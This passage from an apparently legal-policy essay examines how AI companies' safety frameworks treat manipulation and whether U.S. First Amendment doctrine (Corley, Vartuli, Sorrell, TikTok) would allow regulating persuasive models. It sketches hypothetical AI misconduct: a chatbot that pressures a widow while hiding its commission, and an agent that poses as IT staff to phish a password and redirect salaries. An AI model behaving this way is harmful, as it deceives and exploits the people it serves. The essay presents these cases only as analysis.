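Manipulation nevertheless became one of the main risks that companies address under the code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for company frameworks with four primary categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written largely for regulators, uses the same four and so brings manipulation back. OpenAI (2026) presented it in May as an account of how its practices align with the code and with California's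 SB 53, and added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI says that its duties for models covered by European law are to publish a summary of its safety framework, assess systemic risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and record its reasons in a report on each model. It revises the report if those reasons no longer hold, for example after further training or a serious incident, and considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need revision. These duties don't limit how persuasive a model may be. Article 5 of the AI Act separately bans some manipulative practices.

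OpenAI's framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for each of the other three categories, but none for manipulation. A model reaches the second cyber tier, for instance, if it removes bottlenecks for small organisations by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because the category is new, and writes that these risks may be best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release. It currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories.

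Newness cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and wrote three of them anyway.

The new framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a chatbot discusses treatment with a million patients and persuades one in 1,000 to stop an effective therapy, and a tenth of those die as a result. That is 100 deaths, twice the new figure but far below the old one. But the patients would die in different places over months or years, so their deaths would be hard to count as a single incident. The definition suits an explosion or a power failure better than harm that builds up across separate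 conversations.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. Influence operations leave traces in account behaviour that testers cannot see before release, such as one operator writing as dozens of invented people. But monitoring starts only after the persuasion has begun, and developers cannot monitor models that run on other people's computers. Monitoring is also better at finding a coordinated campaign than at noticing a chatbot that gradually isolates one lonely user, because in that case there may be no malicious account to ban.

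OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that, after tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's testers could not reach a comparable conclusion about manipulation, because the company has no capability tiers for it.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory level

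The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, but not manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation in September 2025, building on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations, which included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The 10,101-person study came out of the same programme.

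The current version, from April 2026, still labels the level exploratory. Google says a model reaches it if, through its interactions with people, it can manipulate them well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Testers have to use their own judgment on almost every part of this definition.

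The word "systematically" presumably excludes a model that convinces only the occasional person, and "substantially" excludes one whose effect is tiny, but Google gives no figure for either. A model's average effect alone is not enough to determine whether it meets this part of the definition, because the same average can come from a small shift in everyone, which may not be substantial, or a large shift in a few people, which may not be systematic.

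The change must also affect both beliefs and behaviour. In the petition experiments, a chatbot's effect on opinion was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures. On a literal reading, a model that was very good at getting sympathisers to act without changing their beliefs would not reach the level, though Google may not have intended that.

Google's framework also does not define manipulation, so a tester applying its threshold would have to judge how much of a measured change came from manipulation and how much from honest evidence.

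The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts either. They probably include public policy, finance and health, the subjects of the company's study. A company can leave the list open and add to it as new risks appear, but a legislature would have to write it into the statute. A law that applies only to persuasion about elections, money or medicine is content-based under the ordinary test.

Google's definition refers to interactions with the model, which limits the level to people who talk to it directly, perhaps many times. It does not obviously cover articles or social media posts that a model writes for other people to read. OpenAI's 2023 levels covered both kinds of persuasion, and its 2026 examples are mostly about campaigns. OpenAI's current definition would therefore be a better fit for a propaganda outlet that filled its website with AI-written articles, while Google's would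 be a better fit for a health chatbot that talked its own users out of treatment.

Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be, so even a small chance of a very large harm can count. Google specifies in a footnote that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the level even if a competitor's model is equally manipulative. Google considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the level. If similar models are already public and have few safeguards, reviewers may conclude that releasing another adds little risk. Google does not say how much harm counts as severe.

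The April 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for CBRN threats and for risks from misaligned models, but not for manipulation. A model that cost many people a modest amount of money might therefore never reach any level in the framework.

### The case for modest security

For each critical level, Google recommends a degree of protection against theft of the model's weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards trained into them. For manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second level of a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends the same protection for the cyber and CBRN levels, and Security Levels 3 and 4 for the levels that cover automating AI research.

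Google does not call for stricter security against manipulation because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than in its other scenarios and says society has workable defenses against large-scale misuse. It concludes that security measures that seriously slowed innovation would not be justified. This reasoning is close to OpenAI's criterion that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable to be tracked. Both companies treat the chance to respond as a reason for lighter controls, although Google kept its manipulation threshold and OpenAI dropped its own.

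Some of the experimental evidence supports Google. Most of the effect on policy opinions faded within ten months, and warnings about manipulative tactics greatly reduced a chatbot's influence in one experiment. But the slowness of the harm is less reassuring when a decision has a deadline or cannot be reversed. A false belief can change how someone votes in November even if it fades by January, and someone who sends their savings to a fraudster may never get them back.

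### What the companies report about their models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation as one of four risk domains, and Google DeepMind (2026) says the report's manipulation tests are based on methods from its own manipulation research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has a separate section on manipulation with threat models, an assessment against the critical level, and independent external testing. The assessment is about 11 pages long, roughly twice the length of the one for CBRN. A later chapter on whether the model's safeguards cover misuse and withstand jailbreaks has sections on cybersecurity and on CBRN or chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation.

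OpenAI also commits to documenting its risk assessments in a report on each covered model and publishing details when the model launches. But its framework has no manipulation tier, so readers have no stated level to compare a test result with. If OpenAI reported that a model was more persuasive than the previous one, readers could not tell from the framework whether the increase called for any new safeguards.

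### Effects on listeners without a numerical cutoff

OpenAI's definitions, like Google's, depend on the model's effect on the listener. The cyber and weapons levels are also defined mostly in words rather than numbers, but many of them describe tasks that a tester can watch a model complete, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a protected system.

OpenAI has sometimes used numbers to describe risk levels in other categories. In 2023, one example it gave of medium cyber risk was a model that saves operators more than half their time on key tasks. Under its 2025 framework, one way a model can reach the critical level for self-improvement is by sustaining a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's includes a comparable figure for persuasion or manipulation.

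A legislature that copied these definitions would have to choose the numerical threshold, the topics, the listeners and the comparison group. If it set the threshold at a shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the typical political chatbot in the 2025 British experiments would already come close to it, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence could be enough to push a model past it.

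## Universal City Studios v. Corley: when software counts as function

A legislature that settled on a number would still have to convince a court that its trigger regulates what a model does rather than what it tells people. The usual authority for that distinction is *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a ruling on DVD-copying software by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A year earlier, in a case about software for trading currency futures, the same court had held that some instructions addressed to people were not protected speech. Anyone who wants to treat manipulation as a function has to rely on that earlier case.

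### The program that unlocked DVDs

Film studios sold DVDs with an encryption system called CSS, so that only licensed players could show the films. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. He was apparently trying to build a player for Linux, an operating system with no licensed player. But anyone who ran DeCSS could also save an unprotected copy of a film and send it to other people.

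Two months later Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put an article about DeCSS on his website and attached the program. He said journalists have to show their evidence, and leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans breaking digital locks and distributing tools designed mainly to break them. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it. The Second Circuit upheld both parts of the order.

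The judges first agreed with Corley that code can be speech. They reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that programmers read code and learn from it. They also said that instructions can be speech even if a computer is needed to carry them out, just as a recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven.

Corley's lawyers then argued that code deserved the same protection as a recipe or a blueprint. The judges disagreed because a program can take effect after one click of a mouse, while a recipe produces nothing "without human comprehension of its content, human decision-making, and human action". They therefore treated code as having one part that informs people and another that operates machines. The distinction between informational and functional capabilities comes from this division.

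Corley's supporters argued that code, like a cake recipe, does nothing until somebody uses it. The Second Circuit answered by quoting Kaplan's opinion at length. Kaplan accepted that "functionality" was a stand-in for the consequences of using a program, and that a program's release causes harm only if someone chooses to use it. But he thought it rational to assume that people would use any program for getting past a security measure once it was out, because so many people will do so if they can and copies spread so quickly. Every recipient of DeCSS could copy films and also pass on the program. The line between speech and function therefore rests partly on a judgment about how likely release is to lead to harm.

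The court called the ban content-neutral because it applied to DeCSS only for its ability to unlock DVDs. The judges compared the program to a skeleton key with a slogan printed on it, which the state may ban because it opens jail cells, whatever the slogan says. The ban passed intermediate scrutiny because preventing unauthorised access was a substantial interest unrelated to expression, and Corley had not shown any way to stop the program from spreading without also restricting its readable part. The government could have pursued the people who copied films instead, but the test did not require it to.

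### Bernstein and Junger

Two earlier cases had raised the same problem over encryption software, which the government would not let people publish online without an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that a mathematician's source code was speech. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. The panel thought the code was still protected even though a computer could run it. But the full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* has little weight as precedent.

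In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also protected source code, which a law professor wanted to post online. The judges thought that courts should consider what the code could do when weighing the government's interests, and *Corley* developed that approach.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr criticised the reasoning in *Junger* as too broad. All code conveys information about itself, Kerr argued, but so does a padlock, and handing someone a padlock is not speech. The Second Circuit replied that people can read code because it uses a system of notation, and accepted that most programs may therefore count as speech. A chatbot's sentences qualify far more easily than source code on this reasoning, since anyone can read them.

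### Trading software and obedient customers

The Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) is more useful to someone who wants to regulate persuasion, because the software gave its instructions to people. Anthony Vartuli's company sold a system called Recurrence for up to $4,500. The customer fed it live prices for Swiss franc or Japanese yen futures, and it flashed "buy" or "sell". In its advertisements, the company told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and warned that they would need a "lack of ego". It also claimed that Recurrence had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without disclosing that the trades were simulated. Customers who made real trades lost substantial sums.

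The court readily upheld liability for the false advertising, since the government may punish fraud. The harder charge was that the company had failed to register as a commodity trading advisor. Vartuli argued that Recurrence's output was speech and that nobody should need to register with the government before speaking.

The judges rejected this argument because the company had sold the product expecting customers to make no decisions of their own. The signals were therefore meant to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The judges thought nothing important would have changed if Recurrence had placed the trades electronically instead of relying on the customer to pass them to the broker. They considered the usual reasons for protecting speech, including the pursuit of truth, personal autonomy and democracy, and found that none applied to these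 signals.

The judges kept the holding narrow. Some customers had probably used Recurrence as a source of advice, and for them, the judges wrote, its output "may well have been 'speech'". The judges also said they did not mean to strip protection from the orders that doctors give patients or religious leaders give followers. They sent back an order that barred Vartuli from acting as an unregistered advisor, because it would also have covered Recurrence sold as market commentary. The trial court had to limit the order to systems for automatic trading.

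A year before, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had considered the same registration rule and ruled against the government. The plaintiffs published books, newsletters, websites, trading manuals and software about futures. According to FindLaw, the court found that the rule as applied to them regulated speech rather than trading. Together, the two cases suggest that the First Amendment protects publishers who offer trading advice but may not protect those who sell commands for customers to obey.

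### Persuasion and the listener's decision

On the simplest application of these cases to AI, persuasion is never functional. Under *Corley*, a recipe differs from code because it has no effect unless a person understands it, decides to follow it and acts. DeCSS decrypted a DVD whether or not the user understood the code. A persuasive message, like a recipe, needs all three steps. If the widow in the earlier example cannot read English, or reads the chatbot's message and is not persuaded, her savings stay where they are.

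A drafter could reply with Kaplan's reasoning about causation. One listener's decision is hard to predict, but if a chatbot holds a million conversations, some listeners will almost certainly do as it suggests, just as some people were certain to use DeCSS. But this is also true of newspapers, sermons and advertisements. If predictable influence over a crowd were enough, the government could regulate any successful speaker as it would a machine. Kaplan's argument also concerned people who already wanted to copy films and lacked only the tool, whereas a persuader gives people the desire to act.

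The "persuasion principle" is a deeper objection to counting a change of mind as a harmful function. Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, gave this name to an idea he found across the Supreme Court's decisions. The Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* describes it as the idea that government may not restrict speech for fear that it will persuade people to do something harmful, hateful or even illegal. On this view, the state can act against people who commit the harm, but it cannot keep an argument from them because they might find it convincing.

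David Strauss, a law professor, based his defense of the principle on autonomy, meaning the listener's right to reach her own conclusions. He did not rely on the hope that better arguments will defeat bad ones. According to Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, he thought speech commonly persuades people to do bad things, and warned that "it will not always be possible to talk them out of it". He also allowed that the principle could give way if following it had severe enough consequences. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything might be such a case, but no experiment so far has shown anything close to that.

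The reliance on autonomy leaves room for regulation, because a speaker who tricks a listener takes a decision away from her, just as a government does when it blocks an argument. *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) points out that autonomy theories tend to support restrictions on deception, at least when the restrictions are meant to protect the people being deceived. The same reasoning could extend to manipulation if a court could tell it apart from the persuasion that Strauss wanted to protect.

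### Three accounts of manipulation

The argument is that if manipulation bypasses the listener's reason, it resembles the signals in *Vartuli*, and the state may treat it as something other than speech. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what manipulation is, and the scholars who have written most directly about manipulation and free speech disagree.

*These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, the Next Big Idea Club's summary of Cass Sunstein's book on manipulation, describes it as trickery that keeps people from using their capacity to deliberate, for example by stirring emotions or hiding crucial information. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues that manipulation is wrong because it denies people respect as agents and replaces their choices with those of an outsider who usually knows less about their lives. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be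 Manipulated*, supports a moral right against manipulation but warns that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad. He would begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices.

Helen Norton, a First Amendment scholar, puts more weight on secrecy. In the definition that Cheong quotes, a manipulator covertly influences listeners' decisions to the manipulator's own advantage, without the listeners' conscious awareness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum likewise write of "hidden influences" in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Norton has also suggested that manipulative online interfaces may be better understood as conduct than as speech. This is plausible for a website that hides its cancel button, because the button's position expresses very little. The argument is harder to make for a chatbot, which pressures users mostly through its sentences.

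Inyoung Cheong's *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness, whether or not anyone intended it. A model might steer people because of biases in its training data, and the effect might build up over months. Not requiring intent fits how language models are made, since no employee writes their replies. But the definition is very broad. A chatbot that consistently describes democracy in warm terms, because most of its training data did, could be manipulating its users.

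The third conversation about the fund, in which the chatbot plays on the widow's fear of becoming a burden and hides its commission, would probably count as manipulation under all three definitions. If the chatbot disclosed the commission but kept up the pressure, Norton's definition would fit less well because the speaker's interest would no longer be hidden. Sunstein could still object that the chatbot was crowding out deliberation. If nobody at the company had wanted the chatbot to sell anything, Cheong's definition might be the only one that still applied. If a statute used the word "manipulation" without defining it, a judge would have to choose among these definitions.

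None of the three describes what happened in *Vartuli*. Recurrence's customers knew what was influencing them. They had paid for a program that would make their decisions and had agreed not to interfere. The widow believes she is making up her own mind, and in a sense she is, because she understands what the chatbot tells her, worries about it and weighs it. Manipulation may weaken or misdirect her reasoning, but it still depends on her thinking. *Vartuli* would fit better if a company sold a chatbot as an infallible adviser and told customers to carry out its instructions without thinking.

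### Whose mind was bypassed?

A court that accepted the comparison anyway would have difficulty applying it to actual conversations, because the same words can inform one person and manipulate another. "The offer closes at midnight" is useful to a customer who has already compared ten funds and is about to go to bed, but it gives the widow a reason not to telephone her daughter. The Second Circuit faced a milder version of this problem in *Vartuli*, where some customers treated the signals as commands and others as advice, and resolved it by looking at how the company had marketed the product. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use that could settle the question in the same way.

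True statements can manipulate too. A chatbot could give a cancer patient twenty accurate accounts of chemotherapy's side effects and never mention how many patients the treatment cures. Courts ordinarily protect factual information of this sort, yet the patient might end up with a badly distorted picture. Judges could look for what the chatbot left out, but all speakers leave things out, and somebody would have to decide which omissions mattered. This is a large problem for AI because factual claims were the main source of its persuasive power in the political experiments.

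Experiments also don't identify the people whose reason failed them. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini reversed more fund preferences than the flip cards did, but the results don't show which participants would have kept their preferences if given the cards instead.

Strauss proposed a way to avoid examining individual minds. According to Cheong, his test has courts ask whether the information available, including manipulative speech, would keep an impartial observer from making a fully autonomous choice. Courts already use imaginary people like this, such as the "reasonable person" in accident law. But an impartial observer doesn't share the circumstances that make some listeners vulnerable, such as a recent bereavement or nightly conversations with the chatbot. The test will miss the people most at risk unless courts consider those circumstances, which would mean examining particular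 listeners again.

Companies could cite precedents too. Cheong notes that in 2014 a federal court in New York treated the results of Baidu, a Chinese search engine, as protected editorial judgment, even though the plaintiffs accused it of suppressing material about China's democracy movement. Cheong imagines Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE, gently steering American users towards Beijing's view of Chinese unity. If Congress banned this as manipulation, Baidu could answer that the chatbot's slant was also editorial judgment. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court refused to let a state relabel talk as conduct, which further weakens the functional argument.

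Salib would avoid the question of function. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* argues that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through a model's output. The developer does not know what the model will write and may disagree with it, the user asked because they did not have the answer, and the model has no rights. Rules on output would then burden speech only indirectly, as rules on loudspeakers do, and would usually face a less demanding test. But Salib accepts that people have a protected interest in listening to speech-like output. A rule against persuasive chatbots would threaten that interest more directly than a rule against malware, because its purpose is to keep listeners from hearing something that might convince them.

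### Undue influence and marketing to children

Judges can tell when someone has overcome another person's free will, and they have done so for centuries. If an old man leaves his house to a carer who kept his children away from him, a court can set the will aside for undue influence. The court considers how vulnerable the man was, how much he depended on the carer, how hurried or secretive the signing was, and whether the result was fair. California's law on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and produces an unfair result. Most of what happened in the third conversation about the fund would be relevant evidence in such a case.

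Regulators also make judgments about whole groups, such as children, without having to prove that any particular child failed to reason about an advertisement. The Federal Trade Commission considers how a child would understand an advertisement aimed at children when deciding whether it is deceptive, and federal law limits the minutes of advertising in children's television programmes.

*Vartuli* itself cites such a Supreme Court decision, *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978). The Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had pursued an injured eighteen-year-old in her hospital room until she hired him, and it did not require proof that he had harmed her. Fifteen years later, in *Edenfield v. Fane*, the Court struck down Florida's ban on similar approaches by accountants. It reasoned that accountants, unlike lawyers, are not trained in persuasion, and that their prospective clients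 are experienced in business. A state could argue that a model which beats champion debaters should be treated like a lawyer. But the Second Circuit thought software lacked the physical presence that makes intimidation and overreaching a special danger face to face. The program in that case flashed "buy" and "sell", and a court might see more danger in a chatbot that remembers what frightens someone and answers every objection.

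These examples are a good answer to the claim that no court could ever identify a bypassed mind, but they give much less support to the idea that manipulation is a function. A judge who sets aside a will undoes a transfer of property after hearing evidence about two particular people. The judge does not hold that the carer's words were not speech, and the carer remains free to talk. The rules on advertising and on lawyers concern sales, where the First Amendment gives weaker protection. A legislature could build on them to protect the widow's savings. It would have far more trouble using them against a chatbot that turned adults against a vaccine or a candidate, because there may be no transaction to undo and the speech is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects.

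### Agents that talk and act

AI agents require a separate analysis because they can operate other software as well as converse. In 2001 the Second Circuit knew of rudimentary programs that turned English descriptions into code, and it predicted that computers would increasingly be able to execute instructions written for people. The sentence "Delete the backups" can now be an instruction to a colleague or a working command to an agent. When it is given to an agent, it can count as functional without any theory of manipulation, because a machine receives it.

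Suppose a criminal asks an AI agent to get into a company's payroll system. The agent writes to a clerk, pretends to be from the IT department and asks for her password. She sends it, and the agent logs in and redirects that month's salaries to the criminal's account. Only the message to the clerk worked through a human mind. On the Second Circuit's reading of *Vartuli*, commands to a computer are never protected speech, so the state can forbid the login and the transfers because of what they do. It can probably forbid the message too, as fraud or as speech integral to unlawful conduct.

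A trigger could use this. Testers could run an agent against a mock company staffed by volunteers and count how often it gained unauthorised access. The score would partly reflect how well the agent deceives people, but the law would define the danger as unauthorised access, and no official would have to decide how the clerk was reasoning.

This approach covers less when the agent leaves the last step to a person. If the agent talks the clerk into redirecting the salaries herself, the loss is the same, but she issues every command to the payroll system. The functional test then no longer applies, and the state has to rely on fraud law. If the agent persuades her to quit her job or change her vote, there may be no unlawful act.

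Some rules could treat a chatbot's actions separately from its speech, even where both are legal. Suppose the widow's chatbot can move her savings as soon as she agrees. A state could require a day's delay, or a second confirmation outside the chat, before any AI agent makes a large transfer. The rule would delay transfers prompted by honest advice as well as those prompted by manipulation, but it wouldn't restrict what the chatbot says, and it would give her time to call her daughter.

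## Sorrell v. IMS Health: speech restricted because it persuades

A rule that delays large transfers does not restrict conversation, but a state that wants to restrict conversation because it persuades listeners too well must overcome the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Six justices struck down a Vermont law that aimed to make drug salespeople less effective.

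### Vermont's law on prescription records

Drug companies send salespeople, known as detailers, to doctors' offices with samples and medical studies. The visits are expensive, so companies mostly use them to promote brand-name drugs that are still under patent. A detailer is more effective if she knows what the doctor already prescribes. Pharmacies have that information, and many sold it to data-mining firms, which leased reports on individual doctors to the drug companies.

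In 2007 Vermont prohibited pharmacies and insurers from selling these records or letting anyone use them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Drug companies were also barred from using them for marketing. Health researchers, insurers and law enforcement could still use them. In formal findings, the legislature said that detailing raised costs, encouraged doctors to rely on new drugs before the profession knew how they compared with older ones, and left doctors with "incomplete and biased information" that they had no time to check. It said the records made this worse by letting detailers fit each pitch to the doctor's "styles, preferences, and attitudes". It also said that the goals of drug marketing often conflicted with the state's. The same act paid for a programme to teach doctors about cost-effective prescribing, including drugs whose patents had run out.

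Three data-mining firms and an association of drug manufacturers sued.

### The majority's reasoning

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, found that the law restricted speech based on its content and the identity of the speaker. It let academic groups use the records to argue for generic drugs but barred detailers from using them to argue for brand-name ones. Given the legislature's findings, Kennedy thought the law also discriminated by viewpoint in practice.

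Vermont replied that selling records is commerce, not speech. Kennedy agreed that a rule about conduct may burden speech incidentally, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag. The same example came up again in *Chiles v. Salazar* in 2026. But he concluded that Vermont had aimed its law at speech. He also wrote that creating and passing on information counts as speech, and he saw a "strong argument" that this covered prescription records. He did not need to decide whether they deserved an exception to that rule. Even if the records were a mere commodity, Vermont was restricting access to them based on what people planned to say, much as if it had barred trade magazines from buying ink.

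The law therefore faced heightened scrutiny. Vermont asked for the more lenient test for commercial speech, which requires at least that a law directly advance a substantial interest and fit that interest. Kennedy thought the law failed even this test. Privacy could not justify it, because pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone except marketers. Nor could protecting doctors from harassment, because they could refuse to see detailers. The state's remaining concern was that detailers would change what doctors prescribed. Kennedy answered that they could do so only by persuading doctors, and that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

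Justice Kennedy left an exception for "circumstances far from those presented here". But he cited *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the 1969 decision on incitement to imminent lawless action, so the exception probably covers no more than such incitement. Otherwise, a state that dislikes what detailers say can answer them with its own speech, as Vermont was already planning to do.

### Justice Breyer's dissent

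Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, saw the law as ordinary commercial regulation. He argued that it withheld data that existed only because the government regulated pharmacies, and that the industry denied the data had been heavily regulated since 1906. The law did not tell anyone what to say. Breyer also argued that regulators constantly draw lines by subject and speaker. For example, the Food and Drug Administration stops a manufacturer from suggesting an unapproved use of its drug to a doctor, even in good faith and with considerable evidence, while an independent researcher is free to argue against that use. If such lines called for heightened scrutiny, judges would second-guess economic policy, as they had in the early twentieth century.

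Breyer also took the evidence of manipulation more seriously than Kennedy did. A former detailer quoted in the legislative record called prescription data the "greatest tool in planning our approach to manipulating doctors". Breyer thought that a pitch built around one doctor's habits drew attention away from the science, since a drug's safety does not depend on which doctor is asking about it. His concern is close to the idea that manipulation gets around a listener's reasoning. Kennedy stressed that some doctors found tailored visits "very helpful", because detailers could address the kind of medicine those doctors practised.

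### Persuasive success as the harm

Vermont's law let everyone keep speaking but took away a tool that made some speakers more convincing. A persuasion trigger could easily burden speech more than that, since a developer whose model scored too high might have to withhold it or train it to argue less well. Calling this a burden instead of a ban would not help the state, because the U.S. Supreme Court holds content-based burdens to the same standard as content-based bans.

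A bigger problem is what the trigger measures. A trigger for cyberattacks can count break-ins. Under one that borrowed the companies' definitions, which depend on how far a model changes beliefs and behaviour, the harm would be persuasive success, and Kennedy rejected that premise. He wrote that a state that disliked a trend in public opinion could not respond by banning campaign slogans, picket signs or daytime marches. These all make speech more effective without changing its message. His example also threatens the limits on message length and speed that the experiments with champion debaters suggested, at least if a legislature adopted those limits to make chatbots less convincing.

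Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, the TechFreedom paper quoted earlier, argues that listeners' rights are enough to protect a chatbot's speech, even if a state objects that a chatbot, unlike Vermont's detailers, is not a person. In cases going back to the 1940s, the Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive pamphlets, foreign propaganda and drug-price advertisements and judge them for themselves. On this view, readers have the same right to weigh an argument whoever or whatever wrote it. Courts have not yet settled whether this reasoning covers chatbots, but a law meant to stop listeners from being convinced is more open to this argument than most.

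### How a safety law might differ

The most intuitive distinction is between the listeners. Kennedy described doctors as "sophisticated and experienced", and the widow with savings to invest may be neither. But he used the doctors' expertise to reinforce a rule that earlier cases had already applied to ordinary shoppers. Vermont had also found that doctors lacked the time to check what detailers told them, and the Court still struck down its law. People who cannot keep up with a chatbot's claims have the same problem. The distinction matters for groups whom the law already treats as less able to judge for themselves, above all children, but very little for adults deciding how to vote.

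Vermont did not allege that the pitches were false or misleading, and Kennedy accepted that governments may regulate commercial speech more heavily than other speech to protect consumers, including from fraud. A state could therefore target chatbots that mislead customers. "Misleading" covers more than outright lies, and could include the third conversation about the fund, in which the chatbot hid its commission. But the political experiments showed that models can persuade without falsehoods. Outside commerce, a state may not be able to punish even a plain falsehood. The lead opinion in *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case about lies over military honours, rejected any general rule that false statements lack protection (quoted in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025).

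A legislature could also try to avoid Vermont's favouritism by covering every developer, subject and opinion. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, published by the America First Policy Institute, argues that courts would likely treat an age-verification rule for all chatbots as content-neutral. A persuasion trigger with the same breadth would at least not favour any side. The state could say that it objected to the persuasive power behind all messages rather than to any particular message, and the justices did not face a law like that in either *Sorrell* or the TikTok case. But breadth would fix only one of the two faults that Kennedy found, because the state would still be trying to reduce the number of people who are convinced. Paradis makes a related point when he compares laws on the size of language models to a law on the resolution of images, which he thinks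 would also face strict scrutiny.

Kennedy wrote that the case would have been quite different if Vermont had kept the records confidential except in a few well-justified circumstances. A state could follow this advice by restricting what personal information chatbot companies may keep or use for almost any purpose. That would probably be easier to defend than a rule triggered by persuasion, though still open to challenge. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) recounts how challengers have relied on *Sorrell* to attack California's children's design code, which limits how online services collect and use children's data. Mei thinks current doctrine leads to such results, and criticises it for turning free speech into a general veto on government. Restricting data might not reduce persuasion much either, since personal information made little difference in the British experiments.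 It could matter more to a companion app that has talked to someone for months.

### TikTok and covert manipulation

Fourteen years after *Sorrell*, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the federal government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to accept preventing manipulation as a reason for a law. Congress had effectively banned TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company gave up control of it in the United States. The government argued that China could obtain the users' personal data and could secretly alter what the app's algorithm showed them. The federal appeals court in Washington had accepted preventing each as a compelling interest and upheld the law, even assuming strict scrutiny applied.

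The Supreme Court upheld the law a week after hearing argument, but relied only on the government's interest in protecting data. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral and found that it passed intermediate scrutiny. They concluded from the record that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. They therefore did not need to decide whether the interest in preventing hidden changes to content was itself content-neutral, or which test applies when a law has one neutral reason and one that depends on content.

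Part of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning about the TikTok law makes a persuasion trigger harder to defend. The Court considered the law neutral partly because TikTok could not escape it by changing its speech. Its Chinese parent would have had to give it up whatever the videos contained. A developer could escape a persuasion trigger by making its model argue less effectively. The opinion also contrasts the TikTok law with laws that regulate speech according to its "function or purpose", a description that fits a rule about persuasion fairly well.

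Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately that he was glad his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. Journalists and publishers routinely decide what to cover, and how, without explaining themselves. Gorsuch wrote only for himself and called his observations tentative. Peters argues in *Machine Manipulation* that an AI editor does not serve the values behind the First Amendment, which would weaken the comparison with a newspaper. The comparison is also weak for a chatbot that hides a commission from a customer. But a statute against "covert manipulation" could cover both the chatbot and the newspaper unless its drafters defined the term much more narrowly.

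The appeals court's opinion suggests that some judges will treat covert manipulation as a compelling interest. But the case concerned a foreign adversary, and the Supreme Court noted that foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights in what they do abroad. That limit would not apply to an American AI company. Lyons had argued that the government's concern about manipulation was enough to invalidate the law even against TikTok. Thayer, by contrast, concludes from the case that a law on a technology platform need not face First Amendment review if its main justification is neutral. That goes further than the Supreme Court's decision, in which the justices assumed that review was necessary and carried it out.

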